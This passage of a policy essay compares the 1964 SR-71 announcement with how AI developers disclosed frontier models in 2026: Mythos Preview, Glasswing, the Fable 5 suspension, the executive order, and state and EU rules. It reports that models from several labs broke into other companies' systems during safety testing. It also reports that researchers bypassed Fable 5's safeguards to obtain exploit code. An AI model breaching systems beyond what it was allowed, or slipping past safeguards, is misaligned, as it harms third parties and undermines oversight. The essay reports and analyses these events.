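Better evidence of motive comes from the spring. On 14 April, according to the Miller Center's *Conversation with ROBERT MCNAMARA, April 14, 1964* (1964), Johnson and McNamara discussed releasing information to refute General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. LeMay had said that the Soviet Union was narrowing the gap in military strength, and Goldwater was making a similar claim. So three months before the SR-71 announcement, the two men were already considering disclosure as a way to answer these critics. The aircraft soon became part of the public argument. On 21 August the Congressional Record for the House listed, among new weapons, an observation plane with the SR-71's published speed and altitude. About five weeks before the election, the Air Force invited reporters to Edwards for the first public demonstration of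 the YF-12A, which Aviation Week sent an engineer to watch.

The evidence is circumstantial, but politics was probably the main reason for announcing the SR-71 in July and not the following year. The announcement seems to have done little harm to security. Compared with what Johnson had said in February, the July statement raised the minimum height by 10,000 feet and added that the Air Force would have a reconnaissance version. Johnson could therefore choose a date that suited his campaign. His opponents had no such choice, because even a senator who had known about the SR-71 in the spring could not have used it in an argument until Johnson revealed it.

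### The name

According to a popular story, Johnson was supposed to announce the "RS-71" but reversed the letters, and the Air Force renamed the plane to avoid correcting him. The SR-71 Blackbird (2018), an enthusiasts' website, repeats a version in which Lockheed had to change about 29,000 blueprints, but adds that the official transcript does not support the story.

Graham checked the records in 2000 with the help of an archivist at the Johnson library. The plane is called "SR-71" all three times in both the text of the speech and the recording of Johnson delivering it, but the stenographer's transcript has "RS-71" each time. Reporters received the transcript, compared it with what they had heard, and seem to have concluded that the president had made a mistake.

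Graham blames the stenographer, who may have been confused by Johnson's mention of the RS-70. Trujillo, in *This week in Beale History*, an Air Force article that dates the speech a day late, says that LeMay had the name changed beforehand and that the news did not reach the people preparing the transcripts. According to Aviation Week's editors, LeMay cared because the letters RS suggested that the plane could also carry out strikes, a job he wanted to keep for the B-70. Johnson read the name correctly under either explanation, but the Air Force's is a little more likely, because the same error three times in a row looks more like an old name left in a document than a mishearing.

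## Who is told about AI capabilities in 2026

President Johnson could choose when the public heard about the SR-71. AI companies have much the same freedom with their models, although since June 2026 the US government has asked to see the most capable ones early. The six layers of disclosure apply fairly well to AI models. The method layer includes how the company trained the model and how the model's attacks work, and the actual use layer includes what the company's own staff do with it. Access matters more than it did for a spy plane, because a company can announce a model to everyone and let only a few people use it.

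### Models the public cannot use

*The Hidden AI Frontier*, an August 2025 commentary from AI Frontiers, says that companies spend months testing and refining the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini before releasing them. It adds that a company may wait longer if a model speeds up its own research, because it may not want to sell the same help to its rivals. Some of the best models might therefore never go on sale.

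Nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly how far ahead their unreleased models are, but a few dates give a rough idea. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad and that it did not plan to release for months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after outside partners had used it for several weeks, and the public first got a model of the same class on 9 June. Anthropic therefore had such a model at least about three months before its ordinary customers did.

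The capability gap created by a three-month lead depends on the pace of progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in 2025 that the length of software task a model could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a model three months ahead could handle tasks about a third longer, since 2 to the power of 3/7 is roughly 1.35. Progress has probably sped up since then, so the gap may now be larger.

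Outsiders often learn of an unreleased model from its results. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 5 October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast a computer can solve certain basic problems, such as finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. A month later the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reported that the startup's system ran on a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day.

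Readers learned from these announcements that a model existed, who had made it and that it was very good at mathematics, but not whether it could break into a web browser or what else Anthropic's staff were doing with it. The second proof also showed that a "non-public" model is not always "internal", since another company was using this one. If a developer neither disclosed a model nor published any results from it, the public would have no such evidence that it existed. In Pozen's terms that model would be a deep secret, although most people who follow AI know that the large companies have something better than what they sell.

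Testing can also expose a model's capabilities. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later confirmed three such intrusions by its own models, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). In early August Meta became the third laboratory to report such a breach, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). These breaches happened during safety testing. A developer can plan the launch of a model, but the victim of an intrusion may go public before the developer does.

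### Claude Mythos Preview

The public first heard of Mythos through a leak. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), a lawyer's chronology, reports that a *Fortune* article at the end of March revealed a powerful new family of Anthropic models under that name. Anthropic made its first public statement on 7 April. The leak therefore forced the disclosure of the model's existence, but Anthropic still controlled the disclosure of its hacking ability. The leak may have hurried the announcement, but it can hardly have prompted the whole plan, because the partners were probably already at work when the article appeared.

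In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company described a general-purpose model that could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave three examples:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it
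- a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times
- several flaws in Linux that the model combined to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine

Anthropic did not plan to make this model generally available. Instead it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. The announcement named the launch partners but not the others. Anthropic had also been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

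On the day of the announcement, different people knew these things:

| Layer | The public | Chosen people |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Leaked in March, confirmed on 7 April | Partners had known for several weeks |
| Performance | Test scores and selected examples | Partners could try the model on their own software |
| Purpose | General-purpose, but for defensive security work for now | The same |
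| Sponsor | Anthropic | The same |
| Method | How some attacks worked, for flaws already patched | Software maintainers received details of flaws in their own code |
| Actual use | Thousands of flaws found, most of them not described | Each partner knew what it had found |

For many flaws that still lacked a patch, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its description of the flaw. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the document, and changing even one letter of the document would produce a different string. When Anthropic later publishes the full description, anyone can calculate the hash again and check that it matches the one from April. This let Anthropic commit to a claim without helping attackers. The officials of 1964 had no such tool, so the public had to take their word for what they were withholding.

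### Was the claim true?

An AI company has commercial reasons to describe its model as frighteningly good, so outside checks matter. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, drew on the institute's own tests. It found that the model was a step up from earlier ones, with a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

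In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. It treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities, since an attacker needs both. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen tests into one index and drew a trend line through models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

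Some sceptics had said Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI traced much of this disagreement to a mix-up between versions of Mythos Preview. Some of the published scores came from an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the partners had received a much stronger one. Several of the older tests were also too easy to separate the two models. In one of the UK institute's harder simulations, the stronger version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once.

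The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a huge search at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE reported that some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the AI tools the project had used before.

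Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's jump in exploiting flaws was real, but that its practical gain in finding them was uncertain. Its main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws mattered. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both abilities, so the review firmly supports only the claim about exploitation. The review also suggests how long a head start defenders could expect, since a model exactly on the trend line would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, with a confidence interval from July 2026 to May 2027.

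The defenders could only use that time if they fixed what they found. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and called checking, reporting and patching them the new bottleneck. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) covered a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4 percent were fixed. This figure may understate progress, because the ledger may omit flaws that companies find and fix in their own software. Still, thousands of the reports sent to maintainers describe weaknesses that attackers could use today, and few of those reports can safely be made public yet.

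### Fable 5 and the order of 12 June

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use and called the model's safeguards robust enough. Outside testers had been attacking those safeguards for weeks before the launch. Anthropic may have meant on 2 June that the work was unfinished, but readers would have had little idea that the release was seven days away.

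The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Selected partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. The public could now use most of the model's abilities, but only people Anthropic had chosen could use it for hacking.

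Anthropic shut off access to both models three days after launching them. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received an order to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

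The letter cited national security but gave no details, so Anthropic had to work out what it had supposedly done wrong. A report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner, had prompted the letter. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tried could write the same code. If this account, which comes from the company under investigation, is right, the episode revealed little about abilities specific to Fable 5.

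Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also raised more false alarms for ordinary programmers. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters on a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. DW reported that Anthropic also had to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

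Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and to share its misuse reports with them before publication. The government now gets information on these subjects before the public does.

### The executive order and the unpublished framework

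President Donald Trump had signed the general rules ten days before the letter arrived. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, sets up the following process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the protection of government networks, and several other bodies develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at cyber operations.
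2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models pass a classified threshold. These are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select the partners who get early access.

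The order's text puts the 30 days before the developer shares the model with selected companies, though press accounts usually describe them as coming before public release. If the order had been in force when Anthropic prepared Glasswing, and Anthropic had taken part, officials could have had up to a month with Mythos Preview before Apple or Microsoft saw it. An earlier draft of the order would have given them 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

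Taking part is voluntary, and under the order's own terms this part of it cannot be read as permission for a mandatory licence. Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers still cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the agency will measure their models with or without their consent. The NSA can do this with a model anyone can buy, but it can hardly test an unreleased model unless the developer hands it over, and it may not know that an undisclosed one exists. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology.

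The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said it was complete, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026), but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The tests and thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the framework itself is not classified, but the government did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

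The next day officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies remained uninformed, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. In 1964, by contrast, the NATO allies received the cover story a few hours early.

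Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for so important a technology. Smaller laboratories complained that Washington might be giving the larger ones a head start. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework on 3 September. Six days later, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking for the framework to be published. The same article reported that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download.

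A commentator at Semafor was less worried, arguing that the White House had little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. The commentator saw the framework's real use as showing the government what was coming, which the government would want to keep private anyway. This describes the order fairly, since it gives officials early access to models but no power to reject them. It does not explain why a smaller developer should be unable to read the procedure for taking part.

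The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes, and that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This is a shallow secret, because everyone knows that the framework exists and the order sets out its main parts. But a company whose model is near the threshold cannot tell whether the model crosses it without asking.

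The public may also have lost a source of information about new models while the government was arranging to learn more about them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the government. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), a secondary source. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect.

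### State and European rules

Disclosure is voluntary under the executive order, but California, New York and the European Union require it by law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and, when they deploy a new model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

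SB 53 also covers the use of models inside the company. The published framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A state official may therefore read about the risks of a model whose existence the company has not announced, although the law does not require the company to list such models or describe what each can do.

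For a case like Glasswing, much depends on what counts as deployment. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available for a third party to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Partners who spend several weeks searching their own software for flaws are arguably both using the model and evaluating it.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow and mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. If a model broke into another company's systems during a test and did little damage, the incident would probably not qualify. The law also bans certain false statements about catastrophic risk.

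New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report any incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

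The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 operations, or after learning that it will. This can happen before training ends, so the Commission should hear about a large model meant for the European market well before customers do. Companies can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models by the time of launch, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

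The European duties apply once a company places a model on the market. The Act's preamble excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect the rights of people in the Union. A model that a San Francisco laboratory used only for its own research would probably fall outside the Act.

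| Rule | Who hears | What and when | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (voluntary) | NSA and other agencies | Access to the model, up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | A developer can ask for an assessment, but the 30 days count back from a planned release |
| California's SB 53 | The public | Safety framework, and a report with each deployment | The framework must cover internal use |
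| | Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 15 days or less, and risk summaries about every three months | The summaries deal with internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public and a new state office | Safety framework, and incidents within 72 hours | Largely as in California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office | Notice within two weeks of passing the threshold, a safety report by launch, incidents within 2 to 15 days | Mostly outside the rules |

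None of these rules would have required Anthropic to tell the public in March 2026 that it had a model that could break into every major browser.

### What two companies disclosed in November

In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed information that no rule required. On 22 November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI measured this loss on its own code, and wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

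In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR (2026) calculated from these data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown. For example, if steady growth in computing power removes a fifth of the avoidable loss each year, an avoidable loss of 1.00 falls by 0.20 in the first year, 0.16 in the second and 0.13 in the third. A sudden acceleration therefore suggests that OpenAI had found better methods, greatly increased its spending on training, or both.

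OpenAI had disclosed performance in a very general form. Loss tends to track overall ability, but it does not show whether a model can attack a browser or design a virus. METR also had to rely on OpenAI's measurements, much as Butz relied on official photographs of the A-11, because outsiders presumably do not have the code that OpenAI used for the test. Still, METR got a warning from the record about the pace of progress that it could not have got from released models alone.

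On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

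Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It could still serve selected security professionals, who since October had been able to apply for three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer requests blocked. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait before its own staff use each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Ordinary customers have no set date for the next model, so they may wait much longer for it than Anthropic's researchers.

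## What the precedent supports for AI disclosure

No rule required Johnson to announce the A-11, and none required OpenAI or Anthropic to publish what they did in November 2026. Each time, the holder of the secret chose. The record of the 1960s suggests an argument about how AI developers and governments should choose:

1. A developer can disclose that a dangerous capability exists without disclosing the method behind it.
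2. A secret that many people know will come out, so its holder should choose the moment.
3. Disclosure is due when the value of secrecy has fallen, and not only when exposure is near.
4. Overseers should know before the public.
5. A partial disclosure reveals more than its author intends.

If all five are right, a developer that finds a dangerous capability should immediately tell its overseers and the people who can defend against it. It should tell the public once secrecy does more harm than good, but withhold the method and expect outsiders to guess part of it.

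AI Frontiers compared AI with nuclear power and with laboratories that handle dangerous germs, but nobody seems to have compared it with the Blackbirds in print, so the argument has no published critics yet. Its second premise is the weakest.

### Saying what a model can do, but not how

The A-11 announcement supports the first premise. The public learned roughly how fast and how high the plane could fly, but a Soviet engineer would not have learned from either figure how to work titanium or shape an engine inlet. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends the same approach for weapons in general. A navy might reveal just enough about a new missile to convince rivals that it can hit ships hundreds of miles away, while withholding the technical data.

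*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives a later example from aviation. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked, while allegedly planting false information about how they worked. The CIA reported in 1988 that it had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. This is limited support for this kind of disclosure, since the Soviet Union might have failed to build such a system even with accurate information.

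With AI, learning that something is possible can reveal much of how to do it. A rival who heard in 1964 that a plane could cruise at Mach 3 still faced years of work on metals and engines. But if a laboratory hears that a model has found dozens of flaws in a browser, it may only need to ask its own best model to look, and a criminal can try the same with any model on sale. Scholars of secret weapons debate a similar risk, that secret technology spreads (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020, *Correspondence*).

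News that a capability exists matters less when rivals are already looking for it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) reports that developers were testing their models for hacking ability by 2024. By April 2026, scores on such tests had been rising for over a year. Rivals learned from the announcement of Mythos Preview how far ahead Anthropic was, which was useful to know but didn't show them how to build such a model. This reasoning doesn't apply to a danger that nobody is looking for. If a model found a way to make a nerve agent from garden chemicals, even revealing that such a method exists would start people searching. The developer should then tell only those who could restrict the chemicals.

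A claim is also easy to doubt when its method is withheld. Green and Long take their title from *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an American general dismisses news of a Soviet doomsday machine as a trick. Johnson could answer doubters by displaying an interceptor, but a laboratory can hardly publish a working attack on a browser that millions of people use.

### When states reveal secret weapons

Governments face the same difficulty when their spies catch another country breaking a treaty. They often want to reveal the violation, but the proof would expose their sources and methods. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that an international body can help if it can analyse secret evidence, act on it and keep it from spreading. When the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear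 facilities fell. One drawback Carnegie and Carson found is that the countries supplying the intelligence gain some quiet influence over the agency.

The A-12 created this dilemma whenever it found something. Its photographs of the *Pueblo* were good evidence of where North Korea was holding the ship, but publishing them would have raised questions about what had taken them. The best evidence of a model's hacking ability is a working attack. A trusted tester can examine it and publish only a verdict, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview.

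Publicity can also weaken the rules it is meant to support. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing violations shows how common they are and makes each one look more threatening to other states, so enforcers who understand this publicise violations selectively. AI companies might react similarly to each other's disclosures. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that if one developer revealed a large shift of computing power towards its own research, its competitors might feel compelled to do the same.

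Whether a state should reveal a weapon at all is the subject of a second theory. A weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, but an enemy who learns of it may find a way to counter it. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that in a long peacetime rivalry a state is more likely to reveal a capability under two conditions:

- The state could replace the capability if it lost it.
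- It is doubtful that the adversary could counter it.

The main example is the tracking of Soviet submarines, a success the United States kept secret in the 1960s because it feared countermeasures. A spy ring later revealed it, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of what they lost. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. This was less risky because the United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

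Applied to the A-12 and to AI, the two conditions give these results:

| Secret | Could the holder replace it? | Could the other side counter it? | Advice to a holder who wants to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The A-12 in 1960 | No, since satellites were unproven | Perhaps, with better radar and missiles | Conceal |
| The A-12 and its relatives in February 1964 | Partly, with satellites and the coming SR-71 | Radar could already detect it, but missiles would struggle to hit it | Reveal some of it |
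| One unpatched software flaw | Only by finding another | Yes, with a single patch | Conceal |
| A model's general ability to find flaws | Yes, with the next model | Only slowly, with thousands of patches | Reveal |

The theory fits the timing of the A-11 announcement fairly well but the motives less well, because officials in 1963 and 1964 wrote far more about protecting the A-12 and sharing Lockheed's technology than about impressing Moscow. It also does not explain why the CIA's own fleet stayed secret for so long. That secrecy had more to do with diplomacy than with countermeasures.

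Whether to disclose a dangerous AI capability depends on what its holder wants. A spy plane's owner loses when the enemy finds a countermeasure, but a developer that wants browsers to be safe benefits when their makers patch them. If a countermeasure is easy, the developer therefore has a reason to tell the makers at once. The NSA may have both interests, because it has networks to protect but its spies lose a way in whenever somebody patches a flaw they were using. This conflict is a good reason not to make the NSA the only body that hears about such flaws.

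### Secrets that thousands of people keep

The government never had to acknowledge the A-12 while it flew, even though more than 7,000 people in industry had clearance. This counts against Scoville's view, since he expected the plane to be exposed because so many people knew about it.

A simple model shows how surprising this is. Suppose that each of n people gives the secret away with a probability of p a month, independently of the others. The monthly risk of exposure is then:

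h = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In the 1964 example of the waiting rule, waiting was no longer worthwhile once h passed about 3.2 percent. With 7,000 people, h stays below that only if p is under about 1 in 215,000. This limit is easier to meet than it looks, because the model treats every cleared person as equally able to reveal everything. Many of the 7,000 knew only part of the programme, and all of them had reason to fear for their jobs.

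The CIA could also reduce the number of people with access. A CIA memorandum (1963) reports that in September the head of the office running OXCART was worried about the "vast number" of people with access, and that security staff had begun periodically reviewing who needed it. An AI company can do the same by letting fewer employees use its newest model.

The CIA could not control guesswork by people without clearance, which had worried Ledford's security staff. The premise is stronger if it refers to clues rather than the number of insiders. A secret tends to come out when it leaves traces that outsiders can put together, and AI models leave many, such as mathematical proofs and break-ins during tests. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the think tank America First Policy Institute that argues for closer government scrutiny, cites reports that a successor to Mythos had finished training in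 late June 2026, about two weeks after the government restricted Mythos 5.

Traces of this kind mostly reveal that a model exists. They reveal little about whether it can attack a power grid or how the company's staff use it. A developer should therefore expect people to learn that its model exists, and may as well announce it. But no one should count on leaks to reveal its dangerous capabilities.

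### Counting the people who cannot prepare

McCone changed his mind in February 1964 without any leak, because Soviet radar had made the A-12's secrecy less valuable. Under the third premise, AI developers should disclose for the same kind of reason. But the holder of a secret judges its value, and may always find that it is still high. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise that it will "aim to" inform the government if a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. It gives the company half marks for sharing information because the wording is so vague.

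An undisclosed model can also become more valuable to its owner over time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic revealed that its staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. Keeping such a model secret may not become less valuable to a company until it has a better model, which it would then have reason to keep secret too.

The waiting rule needs another term to deal with this. Let E be the monthly harm to outsiders who cannot prepare because they do not know. V is still the value of another month's secrecy, h the monthly chance of a forced disclosure and D its extra cost. Waiting pays only if:

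(1 − h)V > hD + E

Rearranging gives:

h < (V − E) / (V + D)

If E is at least as large as V, the right-hand side is zero or less, and disclosure is better even when the secret is perfectly safe. E was fairly small for the A-12. Allott's subcommittee discussed other Mach 3 aircraft without knowing about the A-12, and Lockheed's rivals lost time, but no American needed protection from the plane.

Consider again the laboratory whose testers found dozens of browser flaws in April, five months before the planned launch. The following figures are illustrative:

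- Secrecy is worth $10 million a month. Of this, $6 million comes from not telling attackers where to look while the flaws are open, and $4 million from keeping competitors in the dark.
- The chance of a forced disclosure is 5 percent a month, and it would cost $40 million more than a controlled one.
- There is a 2 percent chance each month that somebody else builds a similar model and attacks the browser, causing $500 million of damage that a warning would have prevented. E is therefore 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million.

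Waiting is clearly the better choice if the laboratory considers only its own side of the rule, but not once it counts the harm to outsiders. The laboratory can also tell the browser's maker in confidence. Suppose that this prevents 80 percent of the expected damage, which lowers E to $2 million, but doubles the risk of exposure because more people know. Waiting to tell the public is then the better choice again. Some weeks later, the maker has patched most of the flaws, so there is less to hide from attackers. V falls to $5 million and E to $1 million, and the laboratory should then make a public announcement.

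| Situation | h | V | E | (1 − h)V | hD + E | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, ignoring outsiders | 5% | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 2 | Wait |
| Silence, counting outsiders | 5% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 12 | Tell the public |
| The browser's maker knows | 10% | 10 | 2 | 9 | 6 | Wait |
| The maker has patched most flaws | 10% | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 5 | Tell the public |

In this example, with all amounts in millions of dollars, waiting is worthwhile only if private notice prevents more than half of the expected damage, because 9 exceeds 4 + E only if E is below 5.

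E includes only harm that a warning could prevent. If software maintainers cannot keep up with the reports they already have, as Anthropic's ledger suggests, telling more people about those flaws does little good and may help attackers. More money and staff for repairs would help more. But the public can sometimes act where a software maker cannot. A hospital, for example, can disconnect old equipment even if it knows only that attacks are about to get easier.

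### Borrowing from software security

Security researchers already have a practice of telling defenders first, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the product's maker, directly or through a coordinator, and waits to publish until a patch is out or an agreed deadline has passed, often 90 days. The deadline gives the maker more reason to fix the flaw quickly.

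O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and proposed a similar routine for the capabilities of AI models. A finder, such as a developer or an outside tester, reports a dangerous capability to a coordinator, preferably in the US government. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to defenders, who might be government agencies, other AI companies or firms that make DNA to order. This is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability. It works only if malicious actors don't know about the capability or can't access a model that has it.

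Their worked example closely resembles what happened two years later. Partway through training, a leading company finds that its model is far better than earlier ones at attacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA checks the result and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens its own security. Officials and the company then use the model to find flaws that need fixing. A year later, an adversary builds an equally good model and attacks, with little effect.

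In the real case, Anthropic chose most of the defenders before the government had a formal process. Epoch AI estimated that defenders would have about seven months, which is less time than in the story, and repairs went much more slowly than in the story.

The government's role has also changed. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, an order by President Joe Biden required developers to report some test results. They wanted Congress to create a firmer system because the law behind the order had mostly been used for limited surveys of the defence industry. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In a June 2026 order published by the White House, he directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to check software flaws and decide which to patch first. The clearinghouse resembles the proposed coordinator, but it handles software flaws rather than model capabilities.

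| | Vulnerability disclosure | The 2024 proposal | The 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
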